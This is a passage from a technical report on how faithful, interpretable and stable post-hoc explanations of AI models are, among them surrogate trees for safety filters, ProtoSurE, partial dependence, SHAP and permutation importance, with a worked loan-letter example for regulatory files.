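Gajcin and colleagues also tested the effect of changes in wording. In one test, they added unrelated text before and after 100 prompts from OpenAI Moderation. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by four. They count this as evidence that the rules are robust, but it is a fault in a surrogate, because the rules no longer describe how the filter behaves. If the rules and the filter were about equally accurate on the original prompts, as in the main comparison, they must disagree on at least roughly a third of the padded ones. A provider that measured fidelity only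 on the original prompts would miss this disagreement.

### Can people use the rules?

Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from their own organisation and showed one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's. Each participant then read ten prompts from XSTest and predicted whether the filter would label each one harmful. The GloVE group was right 60 per cent of the time and the GELPE group 58 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, each made 90 predictions, and the GloVE group got about two more right.

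XSTest is difficult material because many of its 250 safe prompts resemble dangerous requests. Its other 200 prompts are unsafe. If the filter's verdicts roughly followed these labels, someone who always answered "harmless" would be right about 56 per cent of the time. Every group was given an explanation, so the study can't show whether either set of rules helped.

The rules' own errors also limited how well participants could score. On XSTest, GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian 74 per cent of the time and Llama Guard 60 per cent. Someone who applied the Llama Guard rules perfectly would therefore have scored about 60 per cent on average. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful than GELPE's (p = 0.04). This should worry a regulator slightly, because the people who preferred GloVE's rules were hardly better at predicting what the filter would do.

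### Comparing sentences instead of asking questions

In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) present ProtoSurE, a surrogate that uses a set of prototypes instead of a tree. Each prototype is a point in a numerical space of meanings, and the nearest sentence in the training texts shows a reader what it stands for. ProtoSurE compares each sentence of a text with the prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results.

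In the paper's example, ProtoSurE classifies a hotel review with sentences about a spotless room, helpful staff and a good breakfast. The sentence about the room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so the sentence contributes 0.87 (0.92 × 0.95). The sentence about staff contributes 0.70 and the one about breakfast 0.45. The positive total of 2.02 exceeds the negative score of 0.45, so ProtoSurE predicts a positive review.

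Wei and colleagues trained such surrogates to imitate four open language models on film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. The surrogates agreed with the models on 89.6 per cent of texts on average, ranging from 70.2 per cent for the smallest Llama model on encyclopedia entries to 98.6 per cent for a Qwen model on hotel reviews. Wei and colleagues don't compare these figures with a constant prediction.

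The method works with little data. A surrogate built from 128 hotel reviews reached 96.5 per cent agreement with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and 1,024 reviews raised this to 98.4 per cent. The reviews don't need correct labels, because the surrogate is trained on the model's outputs. The standard version also uses the model's internal information about which words mattered, but leaving this out lowered average agreement by less than one percentage point. An auditor with only query access could therefore build a surrogate with almost the same agreement.

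Wei and colleagues also tested whether ProtoSurE identified sentences that the language model depended on. When they removed the sentence it ranked highest, the model's classification changed in 18.6 per cent of cases on average. This was better than SHAP and three other methods, but the top-ranked sentence was usually not decisive by itself.

Loan letters would be a harder test for ProtoSurE than hotel reviews. ProtoSurE adds up sentence scores, so it can't represent a rule in which one sentence changes the effect of another, such as a missed payment that counts against the applicant only if the letter doesn't explain it. A prototype about missed payments may also resemble both "I missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment".

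### Size and readability

A provider can usually raise fidelity by making the surrogate larger, but State and colleagues regard decision trees as inherently intelligible "unless their size is large". A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight endpoints, while one with ten levels can have 1,024. A reader can still follow each path through the larger tree easily but can't keep a thousand of them in mind, so the tree no longer summarises the model.

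This trade-off between fidelity and clarity also appears in other surrogates. In Liu and Yang's audit, the language model's formulas were typically three times as long as the human analyst's, which had 42 terms, but their mean R² was less than 0.02 higher. ProtoSurE's explanations generally became more faithful as Wei and colleagues increased the number of prototypes from 10 to 4,000, but a loan officer could not read 4,000 sample sentences. Gajcin and colleagues found that participants struggled to understand GloVE's rules and attributed this to the same trade-off.

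A question that barely raises a surrogate tree's fidelity can still reveal an important rule. In the loan example, a fourth question, about disability benefits, would correct 100 predictions and raise fidelity only from 95 to 96 per cent. A provider that looked only at overall fidelity might leave it out to keep the tree simpler, even though it would reveal the rule the bank most needs to know about. The tree could include this question only if somebody had put disability benefits on the list of features.

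A better approach is to build trees of several sizes and check what each additional question adds. The provider could also build a second tree for the 500 letters that the first one gets wrong. A short tree would be enough for that many letters, and the 100 about disability benefits would make up a fifth of its data instead of a hundredth.

### The case for filing a tree every week

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) recommends surrogate trees for compliance records. For a bank's card fraud detection system, an XGBoost model of 250 decision trees, the paper proposes a different explanation method for each purpose. The bank would compute SHAP values for every transaction. When a customer disputes a blocked payment, it would use counterfactuals, which show what change would have reversed the decision. Every week it would extract a surrogate tree for auditors,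 regulators and internal governance reports.

The case for this is reasonable. A tree is a fixed document that an official can read without special software, and its rules can reveal an obviously improper criterion. The bank can date each tree and link it to a model version. Extraction happens offline, so it doesn't delay payments. A weekly series of trees might also show when the model's behaviour has changed, if the differences between trees come from the model and not just from refitting.

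The recommendation itself comes from a scoring formula. Mestre and colleagues rate five methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and compute a compliance score as

compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability

The surrogate tree gets the top rating on both properties, so it gets the maximum score of 5. SHAP gets 3.4, which rises to 3.91 after an adjustment for systems that act without prior human approval. Fidelity counts only towards a separate score for developers, so a tree that matched the model half the time would get the same compliance score as one that always matched it.

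Adding fidelity to the formula would not necessarily change the ranking. Mestre and colleagues rate the tree's fidelity at 4 and SHAP's at 5. If auditability, traceability and fidelity counted equally, the tree would score 4.67 and SHAP 4.00, before any adjustment. With a fidelity rating of 2, the tree would tie with SHAP. The recommendation therefore depends on the tree's fidelity, which varies with the model, the data and the size of the tree, so no single rating applies to trees in general. Sovrano and colleagues, who included faithfulness and robustness in their ratings for the AI Act's technical file, ranked surrogate trees last of six methods.

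Mestre and colleagues did not extract a tree and measure its fidelity either. They describe their ratings as heuristic and their bank as a representative profile rather than a real deployment, and they say they analysed no new data. Their figures show why a fidelity score would be hard to interpret. The system processes about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which 0.08 per cent, or 3,360, are fraudulent. It catches 83 per cent of these, and 71 per cent of its alerts are correct, so it flags about 3,900 transactions a day. A rule that always predicts "legitimate" would therefore agree with the system on 99.9 per cent of transactions without giving any reason for blocking a card.

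The traceability rating has a similar weakness. An auditor can trace a transaction through the surrogate tree, but XGBoost made the decision by adding up the results of 250 other trees. The path documents the bank's reason only if the surrogate and XGBoost agree about that transaction for the same reason.

Mestre and colleagues analyze only tabular data and exclude methods designed for text. Their fraud model takes 87 defined features as input, whereas the provider of the loan-letter model would have to label every letter before extracting a tree. If the labels left out disability benefits, a tree could omit the rule about those benefits every week and still get a compliance score of 5.

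## Partial dependence and feature-importance summaries

Every number in the other two items in the provider's file, the income curve and the feature ranking, comes from running the loan-letter model itself on altered letters. There is no simpler surrogate model whose outputs could differ from the original's. The numbers are difficult to interpret, however, because each one is an average and some of the altered letters may be unlike anything an applicant would send.

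### From single letters to a curve

The partial dependence on stated income, PD(v), is the average of F(v, rᵢ) over all letters. Here F is now the model's approval probability, and rᵢ is everything in letter i except the income. The table shows this calculation for four letters and three incomes.

| Letter | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: employed, no missed payment | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
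| B: employed, missed payment | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C: self-employed, no missed payment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| D: self-employed, missed payment | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.60 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence curve. Each row above it shows the model's output for one case as a single feature varies, which *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) calls an individual conditional expectation curve. The provider has to compute all the individual curves to get their average, the partial dependence curve, so it could file them too without further computation.

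These summaries are worth including in safety documentation. The ICO recommends partial dependence for showing that a model's output moves in the expected direction, and in this example the average chance of approval rises with stated income. But applicant D's chance halves as stated income goes from £20,000 to £60,000, so the rising average can't support the claim that a higher stated income never lowers an applicant's chance of approval.

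### A flat curve for a feature that matters

In the worst case, opposite effects cancel completely. Imagine that the model's output depends on two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant is self-employed, and whether the letter includes business accounts. The approval probability is 0.8 when the two answers match and 0.2 when they differ. Self-employed applicants therefore do well with accounts and badly without them, and for employees it is the other way round. If half of the applicants are self-employed, the partial dependence on accounts is

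PD(accounts) = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5

PD(no accounts) = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5

The curve is flat, although including accounts changes every applicant's probability by 0.6. The individual curves show this change, with half rising from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other half falling from 0.8 to 0.2.

The flatness also depends on who applies. If only 30 per cent of applicants are self-employed, the average is 0.62 without accounts and 0.38 with them, so the model appears to penalise accounts. A bank whose customer mix differs from that in the provider's test letters would therefore get a different curve from the same model.

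Goldstein and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation of 1,000 cases, where an outcome rose steeply with a feature if a third variable was positive and fell just as steeply if it was negative. A model of many small trees learned the pattern, but its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the feature hardly mattered. They found a milder case in data on house prices around Boston. On average, predicted prices barely changed with the age of a neighbourhood's homes, but they tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and fall in the rest.

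A chart with 10,000 curves is unreadable. Goldstein and colleagues suggest starting all the curves from the same point, so that differences in slope stand out, and plotting how much the slopes vary. A technical file could show much of this variation by reporting, next to the average, the share of letters for which the output rises, the share for which it falls, and the typical size of each change.

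### Letters that nobody would write

Setting every letter's income to the same value also creates contradictions, as with the hospital porter on £200,000. With a conventional model, the output for such a case may be arbitrary because the model has to extrapolate beyond its training data. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) demonstrates this with 200 data points whose two features are nearly equal. A decision tree fitted to the points predicted well where there were data. But to find the average output for a low value of one feature, partial dependence combines it with every value of the other, including high values that never occur alongside it. The tree's outputs for those combinations were far too high, which bent the curve upwards at its lower end. With neural networks, the curves were often too inaccurate to be of much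 use.

A language model can read the porter's letter, but it may react to the contradiction between the porter's job and a high stated income. If it refers the letter because the income looks false, the partial dependence curve will dip at high incomes, even though genuine high earners would be no worse off.

One way to avoid such letters is to compare real ones, for example by comparing the approval rates of applicants who state incomes of about £30,000 and about £60,000. These applicants also differ in their jobs, their debts and the way they write, so attributing the whole gap in approval rates to income would be a mistake, just as it would be to attribute a gap caused by dialect to region.

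Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, keeps every letter close to its original. The provider sorts the letters into narrow income bands and runs each letter twice, once with the income at the bottom of its band and once with the income at the top. It averages the differences within each band and then adds up the averages from the lowest band to the one that contains v:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [F(zₖ, rᵢ) − F(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)]

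The inner sum covers the nₖ letters in band k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. Apley also subtracts a constant to centre the curve on zero. Suppose the letters in the £28,000 to £30,000 band have an average approval probability of 0.61 when their income is set to £28,000 and 0.64 when it is set to £30,000. The curve then rises by 0.03 across that band, and the calculation changes the porter's income by at most £2,000.

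The method also needs fewer model calls, because it uses two versions of each letter however many bands there are. With 1,000 letters and 10 runs of each version, it takes 20,000 calls, compared with 200,000 for a partial dependence curve with 20 incomes.

This method's curve leaves out applicants whose letters state no income, because they belong to no band. Someone also has to choose the bands, and the ICO warns that narrow ones make the estimates unstable while wide ones hide detail. The method doesn't stop opposing effects from cancelling out either. A yes-or-no feature has only one step, from no to yes, so the curve for business accounts would be as flat as before. Apley advises against interpreting any single-feature curve in isolation when features interact strongly.

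### An average of paired prompts

The difference between two points on a partial dependence curve can be written as

PD(b) − PD(a) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [F(b, rᵢ) − F(a, rᵢ)]

Each bracket compares the model's outputs for two versions of one letter that differ in a single fact. This comparison is a paired-prompt test, which is a kind of evidence by itself. For a language model, rewriting one fact in every letter and averaging the results amounts to running many paired-prompt tests and reporting their mean.

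Partial dependence works best in this form. The provider needs only a way to edit one fact, not a table, and it can choose edits that keep the letter believable. Each term in the sum records something the model did, so an auditor can rerun any pair. Pairing also makes the average more precise, because each letter is compared with an edited version of itself.

For example, the provider might add a sentence about a career break to 1,000 letters that don't mention one. If 30 recommendations change from "approve" to "refer" and 10 change the other way, the approval rate falls by two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the provider instead compared 1,000 letters that mention a break with 1,000 different letters that don't, at approval rates near 80 per cent, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and an effect of two points would be hard to distinguish from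 chance. Both standard errors leave out any variation between runs on the same letter. With the paired version, the provider can also read the 40 letters whose recommendations changed, which may show what the affected applicants have in common.

The edit has to change only the fact in question. If the provider has another language model rewrite the letters, that model may also correct the grammar or remove traces of dialect. The provider can control for this by having the same model rewrite each letter with its facts unchanged. If this rewriting alone moves the approval rate by one point, it could account for half of the apparent effect of the career break.

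### Two ways to score a feature

A curve describes one feature, whereas a ranking compares many. Breiman's permutation importance, the rise in average error after shuffling feature j, is

PIⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(x̃ᵢ)) − (1/N) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for case i, L measures the error of a prediction, and x̃ᵢ is case i with its value of feature j taken from another case.

The provider's chart used a different version, which counts how many recommendations change, whether or not they were right. The choice of version matters for claims about discrimination. If the model uses postcode in a way that has nothing to do with repayment, shuffling the postcodes will change many recommendations but leave the error rate about the same. The error-based score would then be close to zero, even though postcode determines the outcome for some applicants.

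The other common score comes from SHAP. For a case x with d features, feature j receives a credit of

φⱼ(x) = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take values from other cases. The formula therefore measures how much the output changes when feature j's true value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Practitioners get a global score by averaging the absolute values of these local scores, (1/N) · Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|.

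In the business accounts example, for a self-employed applicant who includes accounts, the average output is 0.5 if neither or only one of these facts is known, and 0.8 if both are. Accounts therefore receive a score of ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, as does self-employment. For an applicant who is self-employed or includes accounts, but not both, each score is −0.15. The mean absolute score is therefore 0.15 for each feature. The ranking reflects an effect that the average curve doesn't show, but not that accounts help some applicants and harm others.

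### Two features with the same information

Suppose two features are exact copies of the outcome that a model has to predict, which has a variance of 1. A "single-copy" model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. An "averaging" model outputs the mean of the two. On real data, both models are always right, so their predictions are identical.

The two models have quite different permutation importances, measured in squared error. Shuffling the first feature makes the single-copy model output another case's value, and the expected squared difference between two independent values is twice the variance, or 2. Shuffling the second feature, which this model ignores, doesn't change its output. In the averaging model, shuffling either feature moves the output half as far, so the squared error is a quarter as large.

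| Model | Importance of first feature | Importance of second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Single-copy | 2 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The provider might use such a ranking to support the statement "postcode is not used". Suppose every record contains a postcode district and the name of the nearest branch, and each branch serves only one district. If the model uses only the branch name, postcode has zero importance. The statement is true in the sense that changing the postcode alone never changes a recommendation. But the model still treats people differently according to where they live, just as it would if it used the postcode, and a regulator presumably wants to know that.

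Repeated information can also make a strong effect look weak. If a model averages k copies of the same information, each copy has an importance of 2/k², or 0.02 with ten copies. Letters often contain this kind of repetition. An applicant's home area may be apparent from the address, the dialling code, the employer and a remark about the local football club. Each of these could have a tiny score even if the model depended only on home area. Shuffling all the copies together restores the score of 2 for both models, but the provider first has to work out which features carry the same information.

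Neither version of SHAP gives a satisfactory answer. The usual version fills in missing features from other cases regardless of the known features' values, and gives a score of zero to the feature that the single-copy model ignores. A conditional version uses only values that fit the known features. It divides the credit equally between the copies in both models, including the copy that the single-copy model never uses. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two approaches often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

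A model can depend on a feature even if that feature's SHAP value is zero for every real case. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model for data that lie on a ring. The model's output clearly varies with one feature along the ring, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. This is possible because SHAP values also depend on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur, in this case points off the ring, and those outputs can exactly offset the real effect.

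Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose a remedy: shuffling every column of the table before computing the scores. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all the resulting combinations, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature. They also show that a small average score over such data means a small effect, and that this holds for the approximation most people use. The remedy supports the narrow reading of "postcode is not used". It doesn't help with the branch names, because a model that reads only those does ignore the postcode. It is also easier to apply to records than to letters, since shuffling every feature of a letter independently would produce nonsense.

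### SHAP scores for language models that read records

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* contains a natural example of near-duplicate features. The study used about 396,000 loans from the American lender LendingClub, each with 21 features. It trained LightGBM, the conventional program, on 80 per cent of the records, and had three small language models from 2024 estimate each borrower's chance of repaying without training them on the task. SHAP required about 440 calls to a language model for each record, or 110,000 for a sample of 250. The table shows some of the importance scores.

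| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The grade is the lender's rating from A to G, and the sub-grade refines it, from A1 to G5, so the sub-grade determines the grade. The sub-grade ranks far above the grade for LightGBM, while the grade ranks first for all three language models. Someone who read only the ranking might conclude that the grade is a minor factor for LightGBM, even though that model may depend on the lender's rating as heavily as the language models do.

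The direction of an effect can also be puzzling. A higher interest rate went with a higher predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM, but with a lower one in all three language models. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more, so a credit officer would expect the language models' pattern. LightGBM's pattern may be another result of correlated features, since the sub-grade contains much of the same information as the interest rate.

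*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* tested four language models on three tasks: predicting company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. It measured how well each model's feature ranking agreed with LightGBM's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Average agreement was 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The models agreed with LightGBM about the direction of 55 to 60 per cent of effects, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

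These figures don't show that SHAP was wrong about the language models. Two models can have different rankings because they work differently, and some of these language models predicted licence expiries worse than chance. The figures also depend heavily on which features are included. Both studies used the LendingClub records and included Gemma 2. The loans-only study covered all 21 features and found a "strong overlap" between the top-ranked features of all its models. The three-task study covered only the 12 numerical features, which exclude grade and sub-grade, and found exactly zero agreement between Gemma and LightGBM.

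*TabSHAP* comes closer to testing whether a ranking is faithful. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on heart-disease records and on census records used to predict income. Their method removes whole fields from a record in up to 800 combinations and measures how much the model's probabilities change. When they then deleted fields in the resulting order of importance, the probability of the model's original answer fell faster than when they deleted fields at random or in order of importance to XGBoost. The ranking therefore contains information about the language model, though beating a random order is an easy standard to meet.

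Two details of the method would matter to an auditor. First, deleting a field can affect the result differently from replacing its value, because a language model may treat a missing income as suspicious in itself. Second, the method subtracts each record's lowest score from all of that record's scores, then rescales the results to add up to one. Raw scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The least important field always gets zero, however much the model depends on it, so a zero does not show that a field is unused.

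All these studies either made the models' answers repeatable or assumed they were. Shapley values depend on that assumption, as *llmSHAP* (2025) points out.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some of the problems described so far are accidents of particular data or particular software. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result. It concerns local questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's chance of approval, and it holds under the following conditions:

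- The method is complete, which means that the scores for one case add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases.
- The method is linear, which means that if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, one that includes functions made of straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
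- The feature can take many values, and some comparison cases lie outside the small range that the question is about.

SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, another popular method. Under these conditions, nobody can guarantee better results than guessing by looking at the feature's score. Sensitivity is the share of real effects that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-effects that it correctly clears. The theorem states that

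specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case in question and any SHAP score, some model has both. The model can behave one way near the applicant's income and offset the effect on the score at incomes further away, which SHAP also takes into account. A test guaranteed to catch 90 per cent of real effects therefore cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 10 per cent of non-effects, which someone could match by answering "effect" at random nine times out of ten.

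This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight data sets, five tabular (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and used feature-attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

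The theorem is about single scores, not averages over many cases, and it doesn't cover partial dependence or permutation importance. But averaging is unlikely to help much. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs more than the model's prediction already does. They prove that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size and informative about shallow ones, and they extend their results to any finite number of explanations. A mean of 250 SHAP scores contains no more information than the 250 scores. To treat such a mean as informative about a model as complex as a language model, a provider would need an independent reason to think that the model's behaviour is simple in the relevant respect.

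Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on the inputs in question. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to show whether changing any of ten features by 5 per cent alters the output by more than 1 per cent. The test gives no false positives and detects over 90 per cent of real effects, provided the output can't change too abruptly. For a language model, this means making small edits to a letter and comparing the results, much like the paired version of partial dependence.

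### Methods that disagree about the same model

A provider also has to choose a method, and the choice affects which features appear important. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six local methods, including LIME and SHAP, to the same predictions. On data with seven features describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit records with 20 features, and severe on text. When they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important to a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had fewer than one in ten of these words in the same position on both lists.

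The news classifier was a much older kind of network than today's language models, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Averaging over many articles might also smooth out some of the differences. But the pattern fits the duplicate-feature example, where reasonable definitions of importance produced different results for a model simple enough to write on one line. Results may differ because the methods measure different things, in which case none of them has to be wrong. The provider should therefore define "importance" in the file and explain why that definition suits the claim.

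Practitioners don't seem to have a good way to resolve disagreements between explanation methods. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey on how to resolve them, 86 per cent of responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or "don't know".

### Guidance without exactness

Defenders of these methods accept much of this but argue that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, compare explanations to scientific models and idealisations, which help people understand things despite describing them inaccurately. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts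 of an X-ray that had influenced it. In another study, explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Even Günther and colleagues see little problem with using them to explore data or debug code.

This is a good argument for computing the summaries, but it doesn't make them proof. The radiologists had the X-ray in front of them and could judge each case for themselves, whereas an official reading a technical file has only the chart. Hatherley and colleagues themselves want explanations to come with other information, such as a system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

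Importance scores are better at disproving the claim that a model ignores a feature than at confirming it. If shuffling the postcodes changes 300 recommendations, and repeated runs on the unshuffled letters all give the same answers, then the claim that the model ignores postcodes is false. A score of zero doesn't establish that the claim is true, because the model may get the same information from elsewhere in the letter, or the sample may lack the letters that would reveal the effect. The provider of the loan-letter model could start with the 300 changed recommendations, keep those where the new postcode still fits the rest of the letter, and check which districts most often get a worse recommendation.

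## Whether an explanation stays the same when it is recomputed

When the provider shuffled postcodes, 300 of the 10,000 recommendations changed. A second shuffle would pair the letters with different postcodes and might change 280 or 325. An auditor who repeats the calculation and gets a different number has to work out whether the method is imprecise or the model has changed.

### Four sources of change

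| What differs the second time | Has the model changed? | What a different explanation means |
|---|---|---|
| The random sample of letters, or the seed that starts the random-number generator | No | The explanation contains sampling error |
| Harmless rewording of the letters | No | Either the model reacts to the wording, or the feature labels do |
| The model's answers to identical letters | No, but its outputs vary | The provider has not averaged over enough runs |
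| The version of the model | Yes | The old explanation may be out of date, even if it was right |

If an explanation changes because of sampling error, the fault is in the explanation, because the model is the same. If it changes because the input was reworded, the model's output may have changed too. Suppose a letter says "I skipped a payment" instead of "I missed a payment". If the model's probability of approval falls, a faithful explanation should also change. If the probability stays the same but the labelling program no longer recognises a missed payment, the explanation is at fault. Comparing the model's outputs before and after the rewording usually shows which has happened.

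The model's own variation can bias a score as well as make it noisier. If one recommendation in a hundred changes between identical runs, a feature that the model ignores will score about 0.010 on the provider's chart. Up to a third of postcode's 0.030 could come from this, and testing more letters would not remove it. To correct for it, the provider has to subtract the rate of change it sees without shuffling, or estimate each letter's probability of approval from repeated runs. It can also reduce the variation by fixing the seed or by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token each time. But *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that neither setting guarantees that the model will be the same next month.

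To measure stability against one source of change, the provider holds the other three fixed and computes the explanation several times. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, do this for local explanations by averaging the similarity of every pair among R recomputed lists of feature scores:

stability = average of cos(Eᵣ, Eₛ) over all pairs r < s

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. The same formula works for global scores, but large scores dominate it. If four features score 0.210, 0.090, 0.030 and 0.025, and the last two swap places on the next run, the cosine is still above 0.999. Such a high value is reassuring about income but would mislead someone who cares whether postcode ranks third or fourth.

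### Two features that change places

Suppose postcode has a true importance of 0.030 and time in the current job has 0.025. The provider scores each feature on a separate sample of about 1,700 letters, which gives each estimate a standard error of about 0.004. The errors are independent, so the chance that the estimates come out in the wrong order is

Φ(−(0.030 − 0.025) / √(0.004² + 0.004²)) = Φ(−0.88) ≈ 0.19

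where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About one run in five reverses the order. An auditor who repeats the calculation on fresh letters will disagree with the provider more often still, in about 31 per cent of cases (2 × 0.19 × 0.81), because either of them may be the one with the wrong order.

Feature rankings can also change between samples of real data. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, computed SHAP importances for a model of bicycle hire from 1,000 separate samples of 50 observations. One ranking appeared in 69.4 per cent of the samples, and another, which had the month and the working-day indicator in different places, appeared in 29.1 per cent. Random approximation inside the method adds further error. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), two runs of the same procedure on the same credit model and applicant had no feature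 in common among their top three.

Neuhof and Benjamini recommend an interval for each feature's rank. Their method tests every pair of features for a difference in importance and corrects for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that are clearly more important, and its worst is the total number of features minus those that are clearly less important. A file for the loan-letter model might then look like this:

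| Feature | Estimated importance | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | 0.210 | 0.191–0.229 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 0.090 | 0.076–0.104 | 2 |
| Time in current job | 0.029 | 0.021–0.037 | 3–4 |
| Postcode | 0.027 | 0.019–0.035 | 3–4 |
| Purpose of the loan | 0.004 | 0.001–0.007 | 5 |

In this run the estimates for postcode and time in the job came out in the wrong order. A ranking alone would have put postcode fourth, while the last column correctly leaves their order undecided. The file should also give the number of letters, the number of runs per letter, the seed, the model version and the date. The intervals cover only the sources of error that varied in the calculation, so intervals computed from one run of each letter do not fully account for variation in the model's answers to the same letter.

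Using four times as many letters would halve each standard error and cut the chance of a reversal from 19 to about 4 per cent. Using the same letters for both features can also help if their errors tend to go in the same direction, and Neuhof and Benjamini's paired tests take advantage of this. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents procedures that determine how much to sample to identify the most important features while keeping the error rate below a set limit.

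### Trees that change their first question

A surrogate tree is more fragile than a ranking because a near-tie for the first question affects everything below it. In the loan example, a question about missed payments lowered the average impurity from 0.18 to 0.142. If a question about income would lower it to 0.143, a different sample of letters could easily put income first. The next questions would then apply to different groups of letters, and the two trees might look very different while making almost the same predictions.

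The simplest measure is to refit the tree many times on fresh samples, for example 100, and count how often each feature comes first. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines split stability this way, using the probability of choosing each feature and then the distribution of the cut-off once the feature is chosen. If income comes first in 55 refits and missed payments in 45, an auditor should not read much into the top question. If the top question is about income but its cut-off varies between £24,000 and £36,000, the auditor should be cautious about the cut-off.

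Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, try to remove the instability. Their procedure generates artificial cases, has the model classify them, and estimates the probability that another set of cases would lead to a different split. If that probability p is above a chosen limit α, the procedure increases the number of cases from n to roughly

n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²

where z_p is the number of standard errors that corresponds to p. With 10,000 cases, a 25 per cent chance of a different split and a limit of 5 per cent, n′ is about 60,000.

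Zhou and colleagues tested this by building 100 trees to imitate one random forest, a model that combines many trees. When they allowed up to a million cases per split, all 100 trees had the same structure. With real data from a depression questionnaire and up to 500,000 cases per split, 86 of the 100 trees had the same structure. Using that many cases is practical for a small program that reads tables. For the loan-letter model, someone would have to produce hundreds of thousands of plausible letters and pay for the model to read each one, so it is more realistic to report the variation between refits.

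Zhou and colleagues note that random variation in the tree's structure would matter less if the tree replaced the model and made the decisions itself, but a tree that describes another model has to be reproducible.

### Rewording and the flip rate

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the business software company Workday, is the largest recent test of how changes to a text affect its explanation. It compared two older encoder models, which turn a text into a representation for a classifier, with four decoder models, which generate text one token at a time. Each model classified 200 texts from each of three datasets: short snippets of film reviews, news items and full-length film reviews.

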